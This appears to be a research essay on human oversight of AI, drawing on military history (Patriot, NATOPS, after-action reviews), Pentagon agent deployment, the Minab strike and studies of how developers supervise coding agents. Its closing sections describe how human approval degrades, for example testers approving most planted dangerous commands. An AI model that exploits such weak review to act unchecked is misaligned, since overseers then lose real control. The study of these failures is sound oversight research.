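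The finding on wrong advice is stronger, but training may not explain it. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. People who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice, though the groups still differed in their response to wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and none had spent a long, dull shift watching a screen before the aircraft appeared. The experiment also could not test whether people miss a threat when the machine gives no alert.

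### Directive 3000.09

Hawley says that for about twenty years Patriot had to remain under "positive human control," but nobody clearly defined the phrase. In practice, "a warm body" at the controls was enough to meet the requirement.

The Pentagon set out a fuller policy in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement in advance, without anyone approving each shot, by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon, much as a captain does with the settings on Aegis.

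The directive also requires realistic testing, operator training, and controls that trained operators can easily understand. A weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop the attack or request further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

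Weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or mass attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt from this senior review. The exemption covers Patriot and Aegis in their usual roles, though they must still meet the requirements for testing and training. Exempting weapons that have to react in seconds makes sense, but these two systems have the best-documented failures of supervision.

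In May 2026, when the United States was using AI to speed up its targeting in Iran, Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 version as American policy on human oversight of force.

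## How does what one unit learns reach the others, and last?

Three years after Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, a unit testing new Patriot software made much the same mistakes. The Army had investigated the accidents and written down what went wrong, but that had not changed how the unit worked. The US Navy had a similar problem in the early 1950s, when each jet squadron taught new pilots in its own way and crashes were common. The Navy solved the problem better than the Army did, though it took decades.

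### Two aircraft a day

In 1954 the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 aviators. Robert Dunn, a retired vice admiral who once commanded the Navy's safety center, describes the recovery in Naval War College Review's *Summer 2011 Review*. The table combines his figures with those in Naval Safety Command's *The History of the School of Aviation Safety* and, for 2015, Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. The 1945 figures exclude combat losses.

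| Period | Serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Aircraft destroyed | People killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 83.3 | 6,497 | 3,171 |
| 1953 | 51.2 | not given | not given |
| 1954 | almost 55 | 776 | 535 |
| Year to June 1956 | 33.5 | 574 | 406 |
| Last year before the replacement squadrons | not given | 613 | 358 |
| 1999–2003 average | 1.89 | not given | not given |
| 2015 | not given | 7 | not given |

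Naval flying was already dangerous before jets arrived. Jets landed faster, burned fuel quickly and responded slowly to the throttle, which made the old habits more dangerous. During the Korean War, a carrier staff tried to swap 64 jets between two ships in heavy seas, with bad weather over the airfields ashore. The jets began to run out of fuel, and many broke up on landing. One of the staff remembered the admiral putting his head in his hands and shaking.

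Rubel (2010), in *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets*, blames much of the loss on the way naval aviators saw themselves. They were proud of flying by feel and had few detailed rules. This was tolerable with propeller aircraft, which had such similar controls and speeds that a pilot could switch between them with little instruction, but much less so with the F-8 Crusader, a supersonic fighter. Vought built 1,261 Crusaders, and 1,106 of them had accidents. A pilot can sometimes bring a damaged aircraft home, so these figures do not support Rubel's conclusion that 88 per cent of all Crusaders were destroyed.

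### What the Navy changed

The Navy set up a small aviation safety office at Norfolk, Virginia, in December 1951 and renamed it the Naval Aviation Safety Center in 1955, according to HistoryCentral. Rubel calls the Navy's first effort puny, with 25 people to the Air Force's 525. In 1953, a critical report by Captain James Flatley, a war hero, strengthened the case for aviation safety. The Navy began training safety officers for its squadrons, improved its accident investigations and published *Approach*, a magazine in which pilots could read about other people's crashes and near misses. The Air Force punished crews it found at fault. That may have made pilots more careful, but it also gave them a reason not to report near misses. Incident reporting for AI faces the same difficulty.

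The second reform changed how pilots learned a new aircraft. Before it, a newly qualified pilot usually went straight to a fleet squadron. He read the handbook, found the controls blindfolded, heard how to start the engine and took off. More than one novice was ordered to meet an older pilot over a bridge at 5,000 feet and found himself in a mock dogfight. Senior officers arriving from desk jobs could be worse off, because they had to lead the squadron while learning to fly its jets.

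In March 1958 the Navy approved a replacement air group on each coast, made up of squadrons that only taught. Pilots mastered their aircraft there before joining the fleet, and mechanics trained there too. The Navy also moved all the aircraft of one type on each coast to the same base as their training squadron. Pilots from different squadrons could compare methods in classrooms and, as Dunn recalls, over drinks at the officers' club. Pilots in the Second World War had gone through similar training groups on their way to a carrier, but the Navy had dropped those groups soon after the war.

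Instructors in the new squadrons soon turned out to be teaching different methods on the two coasts. In one story, which Dunn admits may be apocryphal, pilots of the A-4 attack jet landed with their speed brakes extended in one fleet and retracted in the other. Vice Admiral Robert Pirie, who ran naval aviation in Washington, decided that there must be one best way to do each job. His staff were experienced aviators and could have written the rules themselves, but he gave the work to the lieutenants and lieutenant commanders who were flying each aircraft.

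The result was the Naval Aviation Training and Operations Procedures Standardization programme, or NATOPS, which the Navy made binding in May 1961. Squadrons and fleets had to agree on the text of each manual before senior officers approved it. Within a year there were manuals for 47 aircraft. As with the radar manual of 1945, readers were invited to send suggestions, which the Navy considered at regular conferences. Evaluators also visited squadrons to check that pilots were following the procedures. They had taken the Air Force's course on how to do these checks, despite Navy pilots' usual reluctance to learn from the Air Force.

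Before NATOPS, a squadron's written procedures changed whenever a new commander or operations officer arrived. No single commander could change a NATOPS manual, so pilots no longer had to relearn their jobs whenever a commander left. Some pilots feared that standard procedures would stop them thinking for themselves in an emergency. Rubel suspects they also disliked seeing the skills that had made them good aviators lose value.

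### How much did the reforms help?

The Navy was changing its ships and aircraft at the same time. The biggest change to the ships was the angled deck, a British idea. On a straight deck, a pilot who missed the arresting wires ran into a barrier or the aircraft parked beyond it. *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) explains that the new landing area pointed to the left, so a pilot who missed the wires could accelerate, take off and try again. A guest post on a naval blog (Rubel, 2009) includes the claim that angled decks halved the accident rate. That is plausible for landings at sea, but the deck could not reduce accidents among aircraft flying from land, which were also widespread.

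The overall rate fell by almost 40 per cent between 1954 and the year to June 1956, before the Navy had a replacement squadron or a NATOPS manual. The angled deck probably caused some of the drop. But the Navy approved a set of conversions only in May 1954, according to Naval History and Heritage Command, so many pilots must still have been landing on straight decks. The safety center and some early jet courses may also have helped.

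Progress then seems to have slowed, since the Navy lost more aircraft in the last year before the replacement squadrons than in the year to June 1956. The rate fell by more than half between 1958 and 1963, when the Navy introduced the squadrons and the manuals.

The best evidence for the reforms comes from the year to June 1959. One in 24 pilots from the replacement squadrons had an accident involving pilot error, compared with one in nine of those who had learned in their own squadrons. Both groups flew the same six types of aircraft, so better aircraft cannot explain the difference.

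The comparison may still overstate the benefit of the new training. It covers the first year of the programme, and the published figures do not include how many hours each group flew. If the new graduates had spent only half as long in the fleet as the others, the gap would shrink to about one in 12 against one in nine. The figures may also leave out pilots who crashed while training at a replacement squadron, and they come from *Approach*, the safety center's own magazine.

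There is no such comparison for NATOPS, because the Navy issued the manuals to both fleets so quickly that no group of pilots was without them. Dunn thinks the training squadrons and the manuals were central to the improvement, and he may be right, but he also lists better maintenance, leadership and aircraft.

Rubel finds that the Navy's accident rate did not fall to the Air Force's level until about 1988, after the more forgiving F/A-18 had arrived in large numbers. By then the manuals were 27 years old. Between 1949 and 1988 the Navy and Marine Corps lost almost 12,000 aircraft and more than 8,500 aircrew. The Air Force did not have to land on ships, so the Navy's training was not solely to blame for the gap, but the manuals clearly could not make a difficult aircraft safe.

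### The after-action review

A manual can tell a carrier pilot how to land because he makes much the same landing hundreds of times, but tank battles vary more. In the 1970s the US Army developed the after-action review, in which soldiers work out what happened in their own exercise.

The after action review replaced a lecture in which the senior umpire of a mock battle told the unit what it had done wrong. Soldiers often resented the lecture. Umpires had decided who won by weighing factors such as numbers, speed and how much noise the attackers made. Morrison and Meliza (1999), in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*, explain that the Army first needed a better record of what happened in these battles. In an early system, every soldier wore a number on his helmet and had a telescope on his rifle. To "shoot" an enemy, he fired a blank and reported the number he saw through the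 telescope.

By the time the National Training Center in California began its mock battles in 1982, soldiers had lasers on their weapons, and detectors registered the hits. Other instruments recorded the course of the battle, and the trainers who followed each unit took notes. A discussion based on memory alone might lead soldiers to the wrong account of the battle, because honest people can misremember what they saw only minutes earlier, as the tapes from *Vincennes* showed.

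A trainer from outside the unit leads the review and asks what happened, why, and what the unit should do differently. The soldiers have to supply the answers. Members of the opposing force may join, since they know how the unit looked from the other side and how many of its soldiers they hit. A platoon's review takes 30 to 45 minutes, a company's about an hour, and a battalion's about two hours.

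In an invented example from Morrison and Meliza, the enemy destroys a tank platoon crossing open ground because a second platoon was not there to cover it. The company commander may know only that he lost a platoon. In the discussion afterwards, the soldiers establish that the second platoon reached its position late, and a driver may be the only one who knows why. He is unlikely to say so if his officers have already explained the defeat or if he expects a punishment. His account therefore has to count for as much as the commander's during the discussion. The commander then resumes his authority and decides what the unit should practise.

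The early trials showed that the new exercises taught tactics well, but researchers did not test the review separately from the equipment. In 1999 Morrison and Meliza still listed the usefulness of the review's products as a subject for research, although Meliza worked for the Army institute that helped devise the review. Better evidence came in 2013, when Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* They found that people who held debriefs performed about 25 per cent better on average than those who did not. Their samples included medical teams, so the result supports structured discussion in general. It does not show whether a battalion retains its lessons a year later, when many of its soldiers have left.

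Garvin (2000) reports in *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews* that the practice spread slowly through the Army. A review also teaches mainly the people who attend it. Even if the company in the example changes its procedures, the next company to arrive in California can still make the same mistake.

### Reports that bypassed headquarters

The German army of the First World War partly solved this problem with lessons reports (*Erfahrungsberichte*), which units wrote after battles. At first, units chose whether to write them and mostly kept them within their own division or corps. During 1915 the high command began to choose useful reports and send them to the whole army. In January 1916 it forbade units to exchange reports that it had not approved.

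The ban broke down during the Battle of the Somme that summer. The historian Robert Foley explains why in Defence in Depth (2015). A division could last no more than about two weeks in the worst of the fighting, so 96 divisions, roughly three-quarters of the German army in the west, went through the battle in turn. Exhausted divisions moved to quiet sectors and gave their reports to their new neighbours, who expected to go to the Somme soon and badly wanted to know what worked there. The neighbours used the reports to train their men and rebuild their defences, often against orders from higher up.

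Foley (2012), in *A Case Study in Horizontal Military Innovation*, argues that this differed from innovation imposed from above or sent up from below. In September 1916 the high command issued new defensive guidance that drew on what the divisions had worked out. In 1917 it made the reports compulsory and told units to share them widely.

The divisions had earlier doctrine and experience to draw on. Cowan points out that in October 1915 official doctrine had already called for at least two widely separated defensive positions, and that fighting at Verdun had shown the value of holding the front line thinly. Like the Germans, British soldiers learned through personal networks as well as schools and pamphlets, according to a review in The Strategy Bridge of work by the historian Aimée Fox.

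Sharing reports directly saved time but removed a check. A division that survived because it faced a weaker attack might credit its new trench layout, and its neighbours would copy the trenches before anyone at headquarters had compared its report with others. NATOPS, by contrast, was slow because every manual needed approval from a long chain of officers. The German method suited a battle in which advice that arrived a month later would be too late. It also depended on units wanting the reports, and most units in quiet sectors presumably understood why they needed them.

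### Who remembers on an aircraft carrier?

Some knowledge is difficult to put in a report. In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts spent time aboard two American carriers, *Carl Vinson* and *Enterprise*, to find out how the crews ran such dangerous flight decks with so few serious accidents. Almost the whole crew changed about every 40 months, and half the officers left each year. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how the crews coped.

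Newcomers had to learn, among other things, how to park aircraft on the deck. If they put a few in the wrong places, nothing else could move. One of the researchers tried it on the ship's model and jammed the deck so badly that the crew of a real carrier would have had to push an aircraft over the side. Each ship was slightly different, so no manual could specify where every aircraft should go. The researchers called NATOPS and similar guidance a "book of historical errors" because it covered what to avoid but included little on how to do the job well.

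Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, carried much of the rest in their heads. They had years of experience and moved between similar ships, and many officers had also served on other carriers. People left and arrived a few at a time, even in the middle of a voyage, so someone aboard could nearly always show a newcomer what to do. Almost everyone was teaching one job while learning another, and the researchers compared the ship to a huge school.

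The researchers concluded that turnover could even help. New officers asked why the crew did things a certain way, and the chiefs had to defend the old method or improve it. People who moved to another ship took useful tricks with them, often as stories. But the researchers also saw good ideas disappear when the person who invented them left before anyone else had adopted them. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, at visibly greater risk.

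The crew also checked one another constantly. Before each landing, sailors set four arresting engines for the weight of the aircraft while up to a dozen people listened for mistakes. In 250,000 landings on *Enterprise*, or about a million settings, no recorded error had cost an aircraft. Even the most junior sailor on deck could stop flight operations if he saw something dangerous, and he would not get in trouble if he was wrong.

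The researchers chose organisations with good records and did not study a comparable ship with a bad record, so they could not show which habits made the difference. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that flight operations are only one part of a carrier's work. *Enterprise* ran aground off San Diego during the research. Roberts thought the flight deck's rule about speaking up would have been useful on the navigation bridge, which worked more formally. If she was right, a good practice had not spread from the flight deck to the bridge of the same ship.

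Crews can also preserve a practice after forgetting the reason for it. *Organizing for Reliability* repeats a story, possibly a legend, about an inspector who asked about a puzzling step in an army gun drill. Nobody could explain it until a veteran of the First World War recognised that one of the crew was going through the motions of holding horses.

### What the Army forgot after Vietnam

A lesson is recorded once it is written down where others can find it, but it is learned only when people who were not there act differently because of it. During the Vietnam War, American units regularly filed reports entitled "Operational Report – Lessons Learned", but most of what they contained about fighting guerrillas did not change how others acted.

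After the Vietnam War, the Army turned back to preparing for a Soviet attack in Europe. Its main field manual of 1976 concentrated on tank warfare, and the opposing force at the National Training Center imitated a Soviet regiment. Soldiers there reviewed their mock tank battles very well, but these reviews did not teach them how to protect a village or work with local police. This focus was partly reasonable, because the Soviet army was the greater danger and the training served American units well against Iraq in 1991. But many officers also hoped never to fight another war like Vietnam, and the Army let its knowledge of counterinsurgency lapse.

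American troops were fighting insurgents in Iraq by the summer of 2003. The Army and Marine Corps published a new counterinsurgency manual in December 2006. According to its foreword, the Army had not issued one devoted to the subject for 20 years.

The political scientist Andrew Krepinevich argued in *The Army and Vietnam* (1986) that the Army had never really taken up counterinsurgency, which fits its half-hearted response to President Kennedy's pressure in the early 1960s. If he is right, the Army had less to forget than the usual account suggests. Some officers and advisers had learned a good deal in Vietnam, but hardly anyone practised it afterwards. Navy pilots used their procedures every day and might crash if they ignored them, whereas an Army battalion could neglect counterinsurgency for 25 years without any obvious penalty. By 2003 nearly all the lieutenants and sergeants who had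 served in Vietnam had retired, so a young officer in Iraq had few people to ask.

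## Are armed forces writing doctrine for AI agents before using them?

The US military is mostly not writing doctrine for AI agents before using them. The Pentagon opened a portal to commercial AI models in December 2025, and within two months 1.1 million people had used it, according to DefenseScoop. Staff were building their own agents by April, and in June the Pentagon announced a network of agents to give commanders targeting options. The Pentagon has written policies for users and trained some users. But its officials named no doctrine for commanding agents when they announced these steps, although internal or classified guidance may exist.

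### From office work to targeting

The portal, GenAI.mil, began with Google's Gemini models and was mainly for office work such as drafting reports. Before it launched, only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, recalled that "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026).

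The table compares the spread of these tools with the rules and training that existed at the time. It also draws on DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026), and Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), which is testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

| 2026 | In use | Rules and training |
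|---|---|---|
| January | New AI strategy calls for agents in battle management | Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons |
| April | 1.2 million users; staff build 100,000 agents in about two weeks | Staff are "innovating on their own", an official says |
| May | 1.2 million users; more than 60,000 agents at work | More than 30,000 people have had training |
| 12 June | 1.5 million users | Written policies for users; 50,000 people have signed up for training, and there is a waiting list |
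| 25 June | Pentagon announces the Agent Network | Promise of testing and oversight |
| September | 1.7 million users, about 500,000 of them almost daily | Pentagon is reconsidering how it integrates agents |

The user figures are rough. The September estimate contradicts Michael's statement in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day. Two days after that estimate, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than the total of 1.7 million. The officials may have been counting different things.

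Training has lagged well behind use. In May, 30,000 people had been trained, or 2.5 per cent of users. Someone drafting a job description may not need a course, and Michael compared the rules for AI to those for a web browser. The comparison seems fair for a chatbot, but an agent can take many steps between a person's instruction and the result, and the person may see none of them.

Samuel Canter, who has worked as a staff officer at the Pentagon and the White House, sees the same gap in ordinary staff work. In *Automating the Action Officer* (2026), he writes that the software to speed up this work already exists, but "the concepts and guidance needed to effectively scale do not." He also warns that offices could become poorly coordinated if they automate at very different speeds.

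Stanley told Congress in May that agents were "replacing static manuals with dynamic, responsible tools", and that some gave guidance on the law of armed conflict. An agent can find the right paragraph much faster than an officer searching a printed manual. But doctrine is partly meant to help units predict what other units will do, and a manual supports this by giving them all the same text. An agent may answer the same question differently for two units, which makes it harder for each to predict the other if they act on those answers.

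The Agent Network is intended for battle management and targeting, well beyond office work. MeriTalk dates its announcement to 25 June. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Pentagon is developing it with the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Officials stressed that the network does not select or strike targets by itself. If so, it probably falls outside Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

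The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but did not say what training or qualification the network's users would need. An intelligence security official outside the programme said that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

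Critics think the Pentagon has also weakened its existing rules. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January memo on AI apparently removed the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. But Kahn and colleagues still cited the directive containing that requirement as policy in May, and omitting the phrase from a memo would not by itself cancel the directive. In Congress, by contrast, both armed services committees put AI governance frameworks and oversight teams into their versions of the 2026 defence bill, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

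There is a good argument for using agents before writing doctrine for them. Stanley says that older programmes gave soldiers little part in development and often delivered equipment that was already obsolete. Project Maven, which began in 2017, put engineers beside the analysts who would use its software. The engineers found that better image recognition achieved little while analysts still had to switch between eight disconnected screens. Nobody could have put that in a manual beforehand. Holley would probably agree, since he thought doctrine had to come from recorded experience. But gaining that experience in office work is much less dangerous than gaining it in targeting, and an agent's good record of drafting reports is weak evidence that it can judge what a vehicle on a screen is doing.

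### Army Cyber Command's governance board

Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks enemy networks, is working out its rules for AI agents while using them. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports how the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described the process in October. Staff watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides which of them an agent may do alone. The command gives each agent a work role that a person would hold and trains it for that role. Every team of agents checks in with a human team daily. Eubank said all the work still had a human in the loop.

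This is local practice with clear authority, since the board decides when to loosen control, not whoever is using the agent. The command can also let agents work alone on one task at a time. But Ceder doesn't report what standard an agent has to meet, or any plan to share the board's decisions with other commands, which may be facing the same questions.

The agent's speed could make the arrangement hard to sustain. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days, so a reviewer who could check the work ten times faster than the officer produced it would still need more than twelve days to review it. The command would have to check only a sample, find an automatic test or give up much of the time it had saved.

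### What tests can't yet show

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines what evidence could support promises like those the Pentagon made for the Agent Network. The researchers collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and argue that agents weaken all of them.

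One assumption is that a test result remains valid until someone changes the system. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval force. An officer coming on watch inherits a current picture but cannot tell what the agent observed from what it inferred. Because the agent remembers both, it may now behave differently from the one the testers examined, but nothing prompts a new test because nobody has changed the software. Recording the model version behind each recommendation, as Kreps proposes, would not reveal the change, because the version would be the same.

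Testers also assume that they can sort cases into groups and try one from each. In another invented example, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving a unit that is protecting the main attacking force, which would lose that protection an hour before its attack. Both proposals are unit reassignments, so a tester who tried only the first could miss the danger in the second.

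Richard and colleagues find that the largest gap is in supervision, where there are no settled criteria for how well an operator must understand an agent, how much time he needs to step in or how many agents he can watch. Until such criteria exist, they argue, a promise of human oversight rests on the operator's presence rather than on evidence that he is exercising control. Hawley made much the same complaint about the "warm body" at Patriot's controls.

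Approval rates alone don't show whether officers are checking an agent's recommendations, because the rates rise both when the agent improves and when people stop checking. Suppose an officer approves 95 of 100 recommendations. He may have rejected the only five that were wrong, or he may have caught five of 20 wrong ones and let 15 through. Richard and colleagues want commands to measure rejections and record the reasons for them. A more direct test would be to plant known errors in an exercise and count how many the officer catches.

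They tested no agents and worked from public documents and interviews, so classified programmes may already have closed some of these gaps. They think testers can still support narrower claims, such as that an agent is fit for a particular role under stated conditions, and they do not conclude that agents are unusable. Commanders would treat any approval as temporary, with agreed conditions for ending it and a named person or office responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

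### The school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and that day a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. Friends Committee on National Legislation's *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths. Common Dreams reports at least 175, most of them children. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he did not know enough to assign blame. Common Dreams cites a New York Times report that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily found that American forces were responsible and had made a targeting mistake.

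Nobody has publicly established whether AI contributed to that mistake. Democratic lawmakers asked Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, whether the military had used the Maven Smart System to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had checked the target. By November more than 160 members of Congress had demanded to know what caused the strike.

The lawmakers had reason to ask about Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how its software can find and label possible targets in live video, and how a user can then choose one, compare the available aircraft or weapons and order the strike. Stanley testified that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war and had cut targeting times "from days into seconds".

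Officials have given different accounts of AI's role in choosing targets. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) reports that American officials confirmed analysts used AI to help identify potential targets. Michael said in June that people still drew up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helped decide when to strike and with what. Both accounts could be true if he meant the lists that planners prepare in advance and the other officials meant targets that came up during the fighting. Neither account explains how the school became a target, and analysts can choose a wrong target from bad intelligence without AI.

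The number of strikes did not by itself make human checking impossible. A ceasefire was in place by 23 April, so even if all 13,000 strikes came before then, the average was about 240 a day. If each target took an hour to check, 30 analysts working eight hours a day could have checked that many. The checks might still have failed if commanders wanted an answer in seconds, or if the analysts relied on the same faulty information as the system. Investigators would need Maven's records and the analysts' notes to find out whether either happened, much as the investigators of the *Vincennes* shootdown needed the ship's tapes.

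Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing was better suited to airing concerns than to establishing what had happened at Minab.

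### Should agents have commanders?

In *The Case for Caution* (December 2025), Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, argues that the armed forces should use AI but not yet reorganise around it. He compares the enthusiasm for AI to the Army's redesign of its divisions for nuclear war in the 1950s. The new units were too small to fight for long, and their command posts were too scattered to direct them well. He also cites Future Combat Systems, a later Army plan for unmanned and automated formations, which cost tens of billions of dollars before it was cancelled.

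Plummer doubts that AI will work as well in war as it does in business, because enemies try to deceive it and battlefield data is poor. In one test, marines hidden in a cardboard box approached an autonomous weapon undetected. He wants more field experiments, and he wants independent testers to try to break any AI system before it enters the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. He selects mostly failures from history, though he concedes that AirLand Battle, the Army doctrine of the 1980s, was arguably among the most successful of modern times. He thinks it also rested on doubtful assumptions about technology.

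In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Cody Nichols (2026) argues that the military should organise agents into units now. He describes running dozens of agents in his basement as a hobby. Their mission is to find underpriced AI hardware, and they keep working when he is unreachable. He would put military agents under a human commander, who would tell them the goal and accept responsibility for the risks.

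Nichols proposes qualifying agents on particular tasks instead of relying on an average score. In 2023, he writes, models had about an even chance of completing a task that took an expert four minutes, and they now have the same chance on tasks that take an expert more than 16 hours. But results are uneven. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had completed.

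That unevenness supports his case for testing each task, but a qualification can also go out of date when someone updates the model. His proposal that units control their own models would help, because a unit could decide when to update and then retest the agent. The example from his basement is weaker evidence, because an agent that misses a bargain on a graphics card harms nobody and no enemy is trying to mislead it.

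Plummer and Nichols disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both want trials on realistic tasks before anyone trusts the results. They differ mainly on whether the military should form units of agents during those trials. Plummer would leave existing units as they are for now.

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic thinks a commander may not be able to exercise any real judgement over some agents. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) imagines a commander telling an agent that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asking which one. The agent chooses which cameras to consult and which reports to trust. It notices a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes in three of the pictures, and names the most likely truck. The commander still decides what to do, but the agent has decided what counts as evidence and how to interpret it.

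Davidovic argues that this initiative and interpretation make agents attractive to the military but also make human judgement ineffective in the parts of the kill chain where agents work. She concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use agents to combine battlefield data or manage battles where lives are at stake, now or in the foreseeable future. She accepts that other uses may be compatible with human control, and she regards a ban as unrealistic. Her article appeared in April, two months before the Pentagon announced the Agent Network for much the same work.

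One objection to Davidovic's argument is that commanders have always depended on other people to select and interpret evidence. Captain Rogers of *Vincennes* acted on his crew's mistaken reports of an aircraft's altitude. But a commander can ask an intelligence officer why she trusted one camera over another, and can learn over months how good her judgement is. How far the argument holds for agents therefore depends partly on whether designers can give a commander an accurate record of an agent's choices, and whether he has time to question it before acting.

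## How do companies and developers supervise AI agents now?

Software developers were the first to use AI agents on a large scale, so they have had more time than most to find out which kinds of supervision they can keep up. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex reads the files in a software project, writes code and runs commands. In early 2026, software work made up nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public service, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

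### What developers do

In the summer of 2025, researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) groups the developers' oversight into four kinds: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

Some developers set limits by writing standing instructions for the agent or listing things it must never delete. One called a file of such instructions the most important asset in the project. Other developers used the default settings.

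Planning took more effort. Developers discussed a design with the agent, broke the work into small pieces and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. One developer had learned not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

Hardly anyone watched an agent while it worked. Developers glanced at its log, or became suspicious when a run took unusually long. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

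Most of the discussion was about reviewing finished work. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would expect him or her to know exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because the developers had not written the code and did not know it well. When an agent fixed one fault, they felt they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else.

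To save time, the developers took four shortcuts. They skimmed, treated the agreed plan as a record of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit".

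Tests are probably the safest of these shortcuts, as long as a person has checked them. If an agent misunderstands a task and writes both the code and the tests, both can contain the same mistake, much as the Mark 14 torpedo and its depth recorder shared an error. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the riskiest shortcut, because developers are least able to notice its mistakes there.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most had generous budgets for using AI. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. People now leave agents running for hours, so developers may supervise them differently than they did in 2025.

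### More freedom, more interruptions

Anthropic's usage records cover far more people than the interviews do, but in less detail. When the company collected them, in late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40 per cent.

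Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about ten sessions interrupted roughly 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 per cent. Anthropic counts a turn from when the agent starts working to when it stops. It explains the difference by saying that beginners check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

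That is plausible, but a count of interruptions leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they have let more bad actions start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published them in February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start.

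The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by January, up from less than 25 minutes three months earlier. Few people would watch a log for that long, so some of the supervision depends on the agent stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

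### One dangerous command

By August 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this figure does not show that people had stopped reading the prompts. To check whether they had, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a practice environment. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. Even if the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about.

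Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people refused 143 of the commands they were shown, or 13.6 per cent. An automated check, which uses an AI model to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

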